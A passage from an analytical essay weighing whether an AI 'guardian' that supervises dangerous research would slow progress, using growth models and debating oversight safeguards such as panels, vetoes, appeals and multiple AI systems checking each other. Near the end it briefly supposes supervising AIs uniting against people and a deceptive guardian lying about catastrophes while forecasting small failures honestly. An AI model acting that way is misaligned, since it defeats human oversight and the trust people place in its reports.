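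If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model with similar abilities would have appeared between August and November 2026. That is only a projection, and Mythos Preview may have been unusually hard to match. Test results can also make a cheaper model look closer to the leading models than it is in practice. Still, the estimates suggest that a company's restraint stops making much difference within months.

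Restricting access to a model may slow rivals a little. Some developers train their models on the outputs of better ones, a process called distillation, and this is harder when they aren't allowed to use the better model. Anthropic has strengthened its defences against people who distil Claude without permission. Rivals may still discover the same methods independently.

Suppose that a developer withholds a result for D months, and that somebody else publishes an equivalent after G months. The restriction protects people for

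min(D, G) months

which means whichever period is shorter. With G = 4, a developer that waits a year gets four months of protection. OpenAI's nine-month release of GPT-2 would be more than twice as long as the gap that Epoch AI measured.

A short delay can still be useful. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that computer security experts commonly delay disclosing a flaw to give people time to fix it. Four months might be enough for Mozilla to repair a browser, but it would be far too short for a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years or a country that has to build factories to make a new vaccine.

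### If nobody else could catch up

A guardian could make G as long as it liked. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a "defector problem", in which some researchers agree not to publish dangerous work and others gain an advantage by ignoring the agreement. If the guardian could stop the defectors, a restriction would last for the full D months, and the hospital could have its ten years. Models that were already public would be harder to restrict, because the guardian would have to find and delete every dangerous copy.

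Competition between laboratories limits the harm from a mistaken restriction as well as the benefit from a wise one. Suppose the tumour viruses are safe and would save 5,000 lives a year, but one laboratory withholds them. If another laboratory releases the same treatment four months later, the delay leads to about 1,700 avoidable deaths. If a guardian withholds it from everyone for 20 years, the number is 100,000. A guardian would need to be far less prone to error than the laboratory to do as little harm through excessive caution.

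A rival's release also provides evidence about whether a model is dangerous. If companies feared a certain kind of model and somebody published one without causing harm, the companies would have reason to relax. When a guardian blocks every release, the absence of a disaster doesn't show whether the restriction was needed, so a mistake could go unnoticed.

Lifting a mistaken restriction might not undo the damage either. Gross found that firms whose inventions the patent office had often ordered kept secret were less likely to patent in the same fields after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without government research contracts. Some may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross thinks it more likely that they did less research. The peacetime secrecy law of 1951 may have discouraged some from returning to those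 fields. Others had probably moved their people and equipment to different work and found it too expensive to move back. These firms had faced at most about five years of secrecy. After 20 years under a guardian, many of the people who knew the field would have retired, and the guardian might have to train their successors.

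## Does supervision reduce stagnation or only move it?

Supervision allows research that a freeze would end, but licences and reviews take time, which could set progress back a few years or prevent most of it. The size of the loss depends largely on whether researchers wait once or at every step. A few simple growth models show the difference. The models don't come from published work, and their numbers are invented.

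### Waiting once

Suppose that technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and the guardian holds every new result for D years before releasing it. The public then always has the technology it would otherwise have had D years earlier. Its level of technology is

1.02^(−D)

times what it would have been. For a delay of ten years this is 0.82, a loss of 18 per cent. Nothing new comes out during the first ten years, but after that public technology grows by 2 per cent a year again, and the gap stays at 18 per cent. Since the rate of progress recovers, this is a loss without lasting stagnation.

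The delay does cause stagnation if it keeps getting longer. If it grows by three months each year, public technology grows only three quarters as fast, at 1.5 per cent. If it grows by a full year each year, the public gets nothing new, and the guardian has imposed an unannounced freeze.

In some fields, a late start may lose even less than the formula implies. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI laboratory that divides its computing among customers, safety research and work on stronger models. Its computing doubles every six months, so a laboratory that starts a year late has four times as much. It can repeat the original research schedule with an eighth of its computing instead of half, and use some of the rest for safety. In the main scenario, the best plan of this kind for customers begins with 7.5 months of safety research, and they lose 4.1 per cent of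 the value of five years of service. These figures rest on a forecasting group's judgements, because nobody has measured how productive safety research is. But a late start under a guardian could have the same effect wherever equipment keeps improving while researchers wait.

### Waiting at every step

Waiting does much more damage if each generation of research needs the released results of the last. Let R be the years of research in a generation and D the years of review. A new generation arrives every R + D years instead of every R years, so the speed of progress falls to

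R/(R + D)

of what it was. Five years of research followed by five of review halves it, and 2 per cent growth becomes about 1 per cent. Over a century, technology improves 2.7-fold instead of 7.2-fold. If researchers had waited five years only once, it would have improved 6.6-fold.

The faster research gets, the more review time limits progress. If AI cut research time from five years to one and review still took five, a new generation of technology would arrive every six years instead of every ten. Progress would be only about 1.7 times as fast, even though research was five times as fast.

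A guardian can avoid much of this loss by letting licensed researchers build on results it has not released. They start the next generation at once, so the delays do not accumulate, and the public receives each generation five years late.

In the example, waiting for release produces a new generation every ten years, so a sandbox helps only if the licensed researchers inside can finish one sooner. To do that, they must work more than half as fast as the whole field would in the open. American contractors who could share secret inventions during the Second World War apparently lost little because of the secrecy. But a few hundred biologists might still be too slow if many of their field's best ideas usually came from outsiders.

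### One slow field among many

A guardian would gate only some research. Suppose free research improves its technologies by 3 per cent a year and gated research by 0.5 per cent. How fast people's lives improve then depends on how well progress in the free areas can make up for slower progress in the gated ones.

Let F be the level of free technology, G the level of gated technology, and Y the overall level. With equal weights, a standard formula in economics is

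Y = (½F^ρ + ½G^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where 1/(1 − ρ) is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one kind of technology can replace the other. At an elasticity of 1 the formula becomes Y = F^½ × G^½, which economists call Cobb–Douglas. Overall growth is then the average of the two rates, or 1.75 per cent. If people need both kinds in fixed proportions, so that each is indispensable, Y is simply the smaller of F and G, and it grows by 0.5 per cent.

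If F and G start out equal, overall growth changes as follows:

| Years of supervision | Easy to substitute (elasticity 2) | Moderate (elasticity 1) | Hard to substitute (elasticity ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75% | 1.75% | 1.75% |
| 50 | 2.1% | 1.75% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 1.75% | 0.7% |
| 200 | 2.8% | 1.75% | 0.5% |

After ten years, all three rates would still be between 1.6 and 1.9 per cent, so people living under a guardian might not be able to tell whether it was holding back a replaceable field or one that everything else would eventually need.

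A freeze would reduce growth in the gated field to zero. In this example, overall growth with moderate substitution would be 1.5 per cent, only a quarter of a percentage point less than under supervision. If each kind of technology is indispensable, a freeze stops overall growth, and even slow supervised research is far better.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) describes the same effect with machines and human workers. If machines can't easily replace people, building more machines can't sustain growth on its own. If AI could do every essential task, Growiec and Prettner think growth might approach the historical pace of improvement in computing, 20 to 30 per cent a year. Similarly, a gated field would stop holding others back if somebody found an unrestricted substitute, such as simulations that made work with live viruses unnecessary.

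The gated part of research may also expand. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) quotes a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. He expected that attempts to keep military science apart from open science would work for perhaps five years. If he was right, a guardian would have to keep gating neighbouring fields as dangerous ideas reached them. In the Cobb–Douglas model, raising the weight of gated technology from a half to four fifths cuts overall growth from 1.75 to 1 per cent.

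### Where progress could stall

Even if the guardian approves research readily, progress may slow down at some later point.

The review queue is one such point. A guardian could presumably run many copies of itself, so its own attention need not limit the number of reviews. A human panel that had to approve every release would be a tighter limit. If the panel could just keep up at first, and the number of results then grew by 3 per cent a year, it would have a backlog of more than seven years' work after 20 years.

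Growiec and Prettner expect slow human decisions to severely limit growth once AI can make them faster. They also expect competition to end such arrangements, because firms that keep people in charge will lose to firms that don't. A guardian could prevent that competition, so a slow panel might last indefinitely. The panel could avoid a backlog by hearing only the highest-stakes cases and checking a sample of the others.

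Physical experiments would also take time, as would building factories and power stations. A guardian might design a drug in an afternoon but still need years to find out whether it causes cancer.

Review may be a small part of the total wait, though. Clancy estimates that a scientific discovery takes about 20 years to become a technology in the richest countries, and another 54 to reach the average person in the world. A five-year review would add little to that 74-year total. Health gains also spread slowly, as global life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019, a level the United States had reached in 1976. If a guardian halved the time a treatment took to spread around the world, it would save 27 years, so most people could get the treatment sooner than they would have without supervision, even after the review.

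The guardian's own ability is a less visible limit. Suppose it can safely supervise technology up to ten times today's level, and may not improve itself. Technology would reach that limit after 116 years at 2 per cent annual growth, or after 24 years at 10 per cent. Progress would look healthy until then, and then stop. Goertzel's AI Nanny would have a similar limit for 200 years, in which 2 per cent growth would improve technology 52-fold. It might become unable to supervise technology safely long before the handover.

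### Inventions that people no longer understand

A guardian that did the dangerous research itself might keep improving medicine while human science declined. Many students would study something else once they saw that the guardian had already answered the most interesting questions in biology and would not explain its answers.

Whether this counts as stagnation depends partly on how progress is defined. If progress means better lives, it matters little who does the inventing. Most people already rely on technology they can't explain, and a parent whose child recovers from leukaemia has gained what she wanted, whether a person or a guardian found the cure.

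The comparison with ordinary technology is incomplete, however, because somebody today knows how to make each vaccine and can train a successor. If only the guardian knew how and it broke down, people would lose the vaccine and any hope of improving it. Many scientists would also miss making discoveries themselves, and a supply of excellent products would not make up for that.

A decline in human understanding would defeat the purpose of Goertzel's Nanny. Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. If people spent the wait receiving technology they couldn't understand, they would be no better prepared for superintelligence after 200 years, and perhaps less prepared.

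Living standards can grow while human knowledge stagnates, so it seems best to measure them separately. A useful test of human knowledge is what share of current technology people could maintain and improve if the guardian stopped helping. The guardian could keep that share high by publishing the theory behind its older products as the danger passed, and by leaving people as much of the safe research as they wanted to do.

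### Can people afford to wait?

Goertzel answered critics who thought the Nanny would make them wait too long by saying that, if it worked well, "we're not going to die in the interim" and life would be pretty good. He added that "a little patience is a virtue", though he admitted that he had little himself and wanted the Singularity "yesterday".

His answer depends on the Nanny's duty to help abolish disease and involuntary death. Suppose people solve the problem of superintelligence early and have 180 years left to wait. Bostrom's timing model uses a death rate of 1 in 40 a year for people alive today. At that rate, about 1 per cent of those alive at the start of the wait would survive to the end. At 1 in 1,400, the model's rate for a world with superintelligent medicine, about 88 per cent would.

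Patience is therefore much easier to recommend once treatments for ageing and common diseases exist. A guardian that wanted people to wait should prioritize these treatments to make the wait bearable. But they may require some of the most dangerous biology, and people would then have to wait a long time for them.

### What a year of science is worth

Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, estimated what the world would lose by pausing science for a year and compared this with the danger it would avoid. He considers only biological dangers. In his main scenario, science reaches a "time of perils" around 2038, when small groups become able to engineer much deadlier viruses. A one-year pause delays this period by a year. After the 74-year lag, the pause also leaves incomes 0.25 per cent lower every year and sets back improvements in health.

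Clancy explains the trade-off with a parent whose child will be born just as the time of perils begins. Let d be the extra chance of dying in each year of that period. One more year of science now means one more year of danger for the child, who may die before having a child of their own, so the parent stands to lose two lives. Only the grandchild lives late enough to benefit. If higher income improves the grandchild's lifetime wellbeing by a fraction x, and better health improves it by y, science is worthwhile when

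2d < x + y

Clancy puts x at 0.125 per cent and y at 0.261 per cent, which gives a break-even danger of about 0.2 per cent a year. His fuller model, which treats health more realistically, gives 0.13 per cent.

He takes his forecasts of the danger from a tournament in which specialists debated with superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting events. He derives an extra yearly risk of death of 0.0021 per cent from the superforecasters' answers and 0.0385 per cent from those of the biosecurity specialists, of whom there were only 14. The lower figure is equivalent to an additional COVID-19 pandemic every 48 years, and the higher one to an additional pandemic every two and a half years. Both are well below the break-even level, so the benefits of science outweigh these deaths. The forecasts may be too low because they predate the AI models that companies restricted in 2026.

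The result changes when Clancy adds the risk that a virus ends civilization, because the world would then also lose its long-run future. He measures the value of that future in years of the whole world's present wellbeing. Each range in the table covers his two models of health.

| Forecasters | Extra yearly risk of extinction | A pause is better if the long-run future is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
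| Superforecasters | 0.00016% | 19,000 to 91,000 years |
| Biosecurity specialists | 0.023% | 95 to 470 years |

Many people would value the future at more than a few centuries like the present one, so if they accept the specialists' forecasts, they should favour a pause. Clancy trusts the superforecasters more. The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to expect less danger. Those most worried about AI also gave higher chances of natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, which suggests that they are pessimistic in general. He puts the chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk at about 6 per cent, but accepts that even this small chance could decide the matter if the loss were large enough.

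A guardian could let science continue while preventing the misuse, an option that Clancy's pause does not include. His results give a rough idea of how much it would be worth slowing science to do this. He compares a dollar spent on science with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In the realistic model, science does 69 times as much good if there is no time of perils, and 48 times as much under the specialists' forecasts, leaving extinction aside. Reaching the perils a year sooner therefore reduces the benefit by about 30 per cent.

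Supervision that prevented only this harm would be worthwhile if it sacrificed less than 30 per cent of the benefits of science. On the superforecasters' figures, the limit would be only 1 or 2 per cent. A guardian that prevented the whole time of perils, or a serious risk of extinction, could justify a much larger sacrifice. But slow and heavy supervision would not be worthwhile in fields where the danger was as small as the superforecasters think.

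Clancy also considers the possibility that scientists have already published everything a terrorist would need. Pausing science would then give up its benefits without delaying the danger. In such a field, a guardian should leave the research alone and watch for people who try to use it to do harm.

### Slow progress can prolong danger

So far slowness has appeared only as a price of safety, but it may also make people less safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, assume that the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe depends on the level of technology the world has reached. If A is that level and δ(A) the yearly risk that goes with it, the total risk is

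∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

and the chance of surviving is e raised to minus this total. The divisor, dA/dt, is the speed of progress. If progress is half as fast, the world spends twice as long at each level and the total doubles. For example, a period that takes 50 years to cross at a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If it takes 100 years, the chance is 9.5 per cent.

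Standing still would be worse, because any fixed yearly risk eventually makes a catastrophe almost certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were sent back often enough, one of those standoffs would end in catastrophe.

They add a second reason for speed, which is that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should be willing to spend more on safety. The yearly risk may therefore rise at first and later fall. In a simulation that starts with today's risk at about 0.1 per cent a year, the world has a 65 per cent chance of surviving in the long run. Suddenly advancing technology by ten years raises this chance by about 0.7 percentage points, a small gain for a decade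 of progress. The simulation is therefore better evidence that speed need not be reckless than that people should hurry.

Critics doubt that a world without new inventions would stay as dangerous as before. One commenter on an earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, thought that if growth stopped for 1,000 years, the yearly risk would fall nearly to zero, since nobody would be inventing dangerous technologies. Another, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, pointed out that if the world is at the foot of a high "risk mountain", it may do better to stay there than to climb.

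These objections concern transition risk, the risk from developing a technology, rather than state risk, the risk from living with one that exists. Gan makes the same distinction for AI. Slower development adds months of exposure to existing models without making the step to a stronger model any safer, and a pause avoids that step only while the pause lasts. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that stagnation can lower transition risk by avoiding dangerous experiments. In a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), they also allow that faster experimentation may raise the total risk. If so, there may be a safest speed, but it is above zero as long as any state risk remains. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write in the abstract of their revised paper that this speed "may easily be high".

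Their argument applies to a world that speeds up or slows down every technology together. They acknowledge that differential technological development, such as promoting vaccines over pathogen engineering, may lower pandemic risk more than any general change of pace. A guardian that supervised only dangerous research would be practicing differential development.

A good guardian would also weaken the argument by making each year safer. At a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, an extra century of waiting adds about a 9.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a guardian kept the yearly risk to one in a million, the extra century would add only about 0.01 per cent. People could then take their time over a dangerous experiment with little danger while they waited.

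Two reasons to keep developing technology would remain. Natural disasters could still end civilization, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner, citing earlier research, put the yearly chance below 1 in 870,000. Once the guardian had reduced other dangers to that level, defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes could matter as much as defences against people. The guardian itself could also fail, which adds to the yearly risk. If the chance of failure were 0.1 per cent a year, the full case for speed would apply again, and the most urgent research would be whatever allowed people to do without the guardian.

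### The conditions for keeping progress

Suppose that all research would grow by 3 per cent a year without restrictions, and that the guardian gates half of it. Each generation of gated research takes five years, and so does each review. The models then give these long-run rates:

| Policy for the gated half | Moderate substitutes | Each half indispensable |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 1.5% | 0% |
| Each generation waits for release | 2.25% | 1.5% |
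| Licensed researchers build on unreleased results | 3%, after a one-time loss of 7% | 3%, after a one-time loss of 14% |

Supervision reduces stagnation in both of the lower rows but avoids it only in the last. To avoid it, the licensed researchers would have to be about as productive as the open field they replaced, reviews could not keep getting longer, and the guardian's ability to supervise would have to keep up with the technology. If the guardian could not keep up, growth would eventually stop at the limit of what it understood, whichever policy it had chosen.

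The last row also counts results that only licensed people understand. Everyone else would be five years behind if the guardian released the theory after each review, and would fall further behind every year if it released only the products.

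## Could people trust a guardian that holds dangerous knowledge?

A guardian could enforce a freeze with only a list of forbidden experiments and a way to catch people who try them. It could stop others from designing a deadlier virus without designing one itself. A guardian that supervises research learns whatever its licensed teams learn, and one that does the research itself learns things nobody else knows. Such a guardian also decides who benefits, by choosing which teams get licences and which patients get treatments.

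Even a guardian that freezes a field has to know something about it to recognise forbidden work, and it might keep some weapons of its own. Bostrom suggests that a global authority that had abolished nuclear weapons could keep an arsenal in case anyone tried to rebuild them. But that arsenal could stay the same size for centuries, while supervised research would keep adding to the guardian's store of dangerous results.

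### Thieves, builders and favourites

A theft would do more damage as the guardian's store grows. Suppose the guardian adds one dangerous result a year, and a thief who gets in takes everything. A theft in the hundredth year would release 100 results. If the yearly chance of a theft is very small and never changes, the expected number of results stolen over 200 years is about four times the number stolen over 100 years.

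A thief might also gain a longer lead than atomic spies gave the Soviet Union. According to Bostrom, who cites the historian David Holloway, Soviet physicists were already working on the bomb and would have succeeded within another year or two without espionage. If nobody outside the guardian's control was doing the same research, a thief could get something that others would not have discovered for decades. To reduce this risk, the guardian could delete methods it no longer needed and repeat the research if it needed them again.

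The people who build the guardian could also secretly make it obey only them. Goertzel considers this risk for his Nanny and replies that the builders would have good reason not to do it, since anyone who suspected them might capture and torture them for the password. That might deter them before the launch, but afterwards the Nanny could protect them. He also suggests an open, international and democratic project, which is a better answer.

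*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests that such a project might require the major powers to agree on a written account of the system's duties, then see enough of its training to verify that the developers had followed that account and hidden nothing. The author thinks it reasonable to hope for something about half as good, with the powers mostly trusting the process.

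Someone who secretly controlled a freeze guardian or a research guardian could probably rule the world, but the research guardian would give them new weapons and unreleased medicines from the first day. They could use these to threaten some countries and buy off others before anyone organised a response.

Favouritism would be easier to hide. A guardian could license mostly teams from one country and cite secret evidence for each refusal elsewhere. Even a guardian that was not corrupt might prefer teams whose safety record it already knew, so newcomers would never get the chance to build one.

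People could test for this without seeing any secrets. They might submit 200 pairs of proposals, identical except for the applicant's country. Suppose the guardian gave different answers in 40 of the pairs, and favoured the suspected country in 30 of those 40. An impartial guardian would produce a result at least that lopsided about once in 900 such tests. The method could reveal bias in an honest guardian, but a dishonest one that watched everyone would probably know which proposals were tests and could hide its bias when answering them.

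Honest mistakes are a problem as well, because outsiders can't check a conclusion when the evidence is secret, and they may eventually stop trying. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) discuss this danger in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of ways to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. They mention APACHE, a computer system that advises doctors. As doctors come to trust it, they may follow its recommendations routinely and find them harder to challenge. Officials also like to follow procedure because it protects them from blame. They would be held responsible for any disaster that followed if they overruled the guardian and released a result, but not if they agreed to withhold it and patients died waiting.

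### Would a guardian be easier to build than a friendly AI?

According to LessWrong's summary, Muehlhauser and Salamon object that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly AI. If they are right, there is much less reason to build a Nanny first.

Part of the difficulty is choosing the guardian's goals. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a warning that every moral theory so far would have bad consequences if a superintelligent machine carried it out. For example, a machine told to satisfy people's preferences might alter their brains so that they wanted things that were easy to provide.

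Goertzel's Nanny would face the same difficulty. It is supposed to avoid actions that a strong majority would oppose if they knew about them in advance, so it has to predict what billions of people would think about things they have never heard of. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar, an AI that would work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more and thought faster. Goertzel calls Yudkowsky's ideas extremely speculative. The Nanny's task is similar but easier, because it has to predict only what people would object to, not everything they would want.

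Goertzel wrote before Muehlhauser and Salamon raised their objection, and he answers a stronger claim, that a Nanny would be *harder* to build than a self-improving AI that stays friendly. He finds this wholly implausible because a Nanny that hardly modifies itself doesn't have to keep its goals intact through radical change. He also thinks that creating something massively more intelligent than oneself involves a huge uncertainty that research can probably never remove, and that a mildly superhuman Nanny would involve much less uncertainty.

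This is a good answer to the worry that the Nanny's goals might change, but not to the worry that they were wrong from the start, since a Nanny that never changes will keep its mistaken goals too. Goertzel admits that specifying the goals precisely is a tough problem with no perfect solution. His whole reply to the objection that someone might notice a fatal flaw shortly after launch is "Oops." He gives the Nanny a duty to listen when people think it has misread its goals, but accepts that it might misread that duty too.

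His confidence also depended on the kind of AI he expected. He thought it would be manageable to turn an AI into a Nanny if its designers had given it an explicit list of goals. The problem might be more serious, he wrote, if they had copied the human brain without understanding how it represents things. Today's leading systems are large neural networks. Their developers train them instead of listing their goals, and only partly understand how they work inside. In that respect, these systems look more like the second case.

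Supervising open-ended research weakens his reply further. A guardian with fixed intelligence will eventually encounter research it can't judge, but letting it improve itself would remove the restriction that made it easier to build. New discoveries can also change what its goals mean. For example, the Nanny is supposed to help abolish involuntary death. If researchers learned to copy minds, it would have to decide whether deleting one of two copies counted as a death. That question might never arise if such research were frozen.

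A guardian with a short list of bans could also leave most questions of fairness to human governments, but one that releases cures has to weigh one group's lives against another's, or at least know when to ask. So Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection applies more strongly to supervised research than to a narrow freeze. Goertzel's reply still has some value if people keep the guardian's job small, for instance by letting it supervise only biology.

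### Would open science be safer?

Some defenders of open inquiry would refuse to build any guardian, even if they believed the urn contained black balls. They argue that most dangerous technologies have several possible antidotes. For example, vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could each limit the harm from an engineered plague. Somebody is more likely to find an antidote in time if many people are inventing independently, and a central authority that slows research may also slow the development of antidotes.

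A small model shows how far this argument goes. Imagine an urn of 100 balls with one danger and one antidote to it. If people draw the balls singly, the antidote comes out first half the time. If they draw k at once, and an antidote in the same handful counts as soon enough, the chance that it arrives in time is

½ + (k − 1)/(2 × 99)

Drawing ten at a time raises the chance from 50 to about 55 per cent, and drawing 50 raises it to 75. The number of antidotes matters more. With three, the chance is 75 per cent even when people draw one ball at a time. With none, it is zero however many they draw at once. The argument for open science is therefore good only if there are plenty of defences to find.

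One argument for dispersing power is that an institution able to protect people won't necessarily do so. A ruler that has to control technology forever has a reason to suppress any invention that might weaken its control, and to develop weapons that strengthen it. Several twentieth-century governments killed millions of their own citizens, and a world government that did the same would have no neighbours to stop it or take in refugees.

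This history is about human rulers, and Goertzel denies that it applies to machines because he regards "power corrupts" as a statement about human psychology. He also rejects an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that almost any advanced AI would seek resources and power. Goertzel thinks this argument applies mainly to AIs that compete with rivals of similar strength. But Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a version in which an AI without rivals may still seek extra resources, because they help with nearly any goal.

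Goertzel is probably right that a machine need not share a dictator's vanity, but even a perfectly loyal guardian could end up suppressing some of the same things as a tyrant. His Nanny has a duty to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do its job. It might ban strong encryption because it could hide a plot to release a plague, even though most people would use it for ordinary messages.

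### Surveillance that makes enemies

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković warns that surveillance could create the people it is meant to stop. Bostrom's argument assumes that a few people would destroy civilization if they could. Ćirković points out that their number isn't fixed, and proposes that a significant fraction of them are radicalised by totalitarian rule. Growing surveillance could lead to creeping totalitarianism, which would produce more would-be destroyers and make the world more vulnerable.

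Ćirković names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and years later she invites aliens to invade the Earth. The novel is not evidence for the effect, and Ćirković asks for research on how this kind of radicalisation happens.

An argument by Bostrom suggests the effect might be smaller than it sounds. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so nobody knows how many willing attackers it would take to destroy civilization. He therefore thinks halving the number of willing attackers might cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. By the same reasoning, multiplying their number by ten would raise the risk by roughly 17 to 33 per cent. Ćirković replies that even an easily used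 weapon probably requires a minimum number of people working together, so having fewer willing attackers would at least buy time.

Supervised research might embitter the people who know the most dangerous things, if the guardian confined scientists to a sandbox or watched them for life after they left. Ye sends her message from a secret military base, where the authorities had put her to work because she was brilliant. A freeze would create resentful scientists too, but they would know less.

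Ćirković would like researchers to map technology in advance instead of relying on surveillance. The map would show which inventions lead to which and where the dangers lie, so people could avoid developing the dangerous ones. With such a map, a guardian could ban a narrow path of research and license everything around it. But a detailed map of undiscovered weapons would also be the most valuable thing in the guardian's store.

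### Could anything weaker work?

Bostrom replies to such critics that weaker measures may not be enough. Governments can restrict materials, but not if the weapon uses things found in every home. They can threaten attackers with punishment, but he thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. More careful laboratories help little once everyone else has the method.

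If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to watch its citizens closely would endanger all the others, even if it refused out of respect for privacy. Bostrom imagines a blogger explaining how to turn last week's scientific paper into a weapon, which could leave governments only days or hours to act. A surveillance system takes years to build, so it might have to exist beforehand, perhaps on standby.

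Bostrom acknowledges the dangers of surveillance and world government. Despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could impose its views on everyone. People who thought they were always being recorded might become bland and cautious. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a special interest or a vicious ideology captured it, the government might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live. Even a system on standby would make oppression more likely. Bostrom argues only that protection from black balls should be weighed against these dangers, not that the benefits outweigh them.

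Ćirković accepts much of this. He offers his proposals as additions to Bostrom's, and grants that near-total surveillance might be necessary in an unlucky world. They disagree mainly about what to try first.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis can justify a guardian with the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as releasing a plague. Controlling what scientists may learn involves very different decisions, such as choosing between two respectable research teams or judging whether a cure is worth a small risk. Giving a guardian this power would require a further argument and better safeguards.

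### Panels, vetoes and systems that watch each other

The night-watchman post suggests that a panel should settle disputes about what the system's duties mean, as courts do with laws. Its members might be people, AIs or people with AI help. A panel could stop a guardian from gradually reading its rules too broadly, for example by treating ordinary crop research as a bioweapons threat. It would delay only the disputed cases, perhaps by months. But the panel would be much worse at catching factual errors, because it would probably rely on the guardian's own account of the danger.

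The post also suggests that the guardian could simulate a panel and do whatever its members would agree on. This would take almost no time, but it would hardly be an outside check, since any mistake in how the guardian models people would also affect the simulated panel. One commenter doubts that powerful countries would accept impartial judges. They have rarely deferred to human ones, even though people with little stake in a dispute can be found.

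For larger mistakes, the author proposes letting the major powers amend the system's duties or retire it, but only by consensus. This supplies the missing answer to Goertzel's "Oops" by letting people correct a flaw they discover after launch. But requiring consensus could delay the correction indefinitely. If each of five powers had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to a sensible change, independently of the others, all five would agree 59 per cent of the time. Ten powers would agree 35 per cent of the time. Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly object to another scheme that requires consensus, noting that anyone who would lose from a change can block it. If the guardian favoured one country, that country would have a strong reason to veto a correction.

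A veto would be especially awkward because the night watchman is supposed to resist any change outside the agreed procedure, so it would have to stop people from fixing a flaw they could see in it. Requiring different majorities for different decisions could reduce this danger. Expanding the guardian's powers might need consensus, while a simple majority could suspend its dangerous research, since its policing would continue.

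The consensus rule also depends on which countries count as major powers. The author doesn't want the rules to name the United States and China, because they might matter far less in 100 years. That is sensible, but somebody would have to decide when a country had joined or left the group.

The post's third safeguard is to divide the guardian into several systems. One might decide what to do, another check that the decision was within the rules, and another carry it out. Alternatively, an American system could watch most of the world while a Chinese one watched the United States and its allies. Either arrangement might expose a hidden override in one system, unless the same people built them all. Sotala and Yampolskiy caution that AIs policing one another can catch a single AI that goes wrong, but not a design flaw that most of them share. The AIs might also unite against people.

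Disagreements between the systems would cause delay, so the rules should specify what happens in the meantime. The guardian should wait if the systems disagree about releasing a virus, but waiting could be fatal if they disagree about stopping someone else from releasing one, so in that case any one of them should perhaps be able to act. Dividing the guardian into several systems also makes theft easier, because each system that checks research needs access to it. If three systems each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak every year, the yearly chance of at least one leak would be about 3 in 1,000.

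### Reasons, appeals and outside review

Like courts and regulators, a guardian could also publish its reasons for every refusal, which would help people notice favouritism, inconsistent decisions and bans that had outlived their purpose. Writing the reasons would cause little delay. The difficulty is deciding how much to reveal. Bostrom observes that a ban on nuclear physics would have been even harder to defend because the government could not have explained it in detail, and that an opponent of the ban might have published the secret to make a point.

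A guardian might publish the kind of harm it feared, the rough number of lives at stake and the date of its next review, but keep secret how the harm could be caused. On the same day, it could write out its full reasons and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of that document, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Once the danger had passed, it could release the document, and people could use the code to confirm that the guardian hadn't changed its reasons. This works only if the guardian can't write a different document with the same code, and it doesn't prove that the reasons were true.

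Appeals would catch cases where an applicant knew something the guardian had missed, but they might also overturn correct refusals. In the earlier example of 100,000 proposals, the guardian refused 999 harmless projects and 99 catastrophic ones, and licensed one catastrophic project. Suppose everyone it refused appealed, and the appeal panel overturned 80 per cent of the wrong refusals and 5 per cent of the right ones. The panel would license about 800 harmless projects, but also about five catastrophic ones. To license fewer than one catastrophic project, it could overturn no more than about 1 per cent of the right refusals.

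A successful appeal should therefore not lead straight to a licence when the stakes are that high. It could require the guardian to examine the project again, or let the team carry out the project in a sandbox. Applicants would have to wait for the appeal and then for any second examination. They would also struggle to argue against evidence they couldn't see. British courts face this problem in some national security cases, where a lawyer with security clearance sees the secret evidence and argues for a client, but generally can't discuss that evidence with the client. A guardian could let scientists do the same for applicants.

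Independent reviewers could go further and examine withheld results themselves. They might discover that a cure was safe after all, or that the guardian was withholding something only because nobody had asked about it. Their review need not delay anything, since the results are already being withheld. But any reviewer might leak a secret. If 20 reviewers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so every year, the chance of at least one leak over 20 years would be about 33 per cent. The guardian could show each reviewer only a few results, but then none of them would notice a pattern across the whole store.

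Reviewers could also check the guardian's judgement on smaller questions. If it gave each of 500 sandbox experiments a 10 per cent chance of failing and about 50 failed, that would be useful evidence of its skill. However, a deceptive guardian could forecast small failures honestly and lie about catastrophes.

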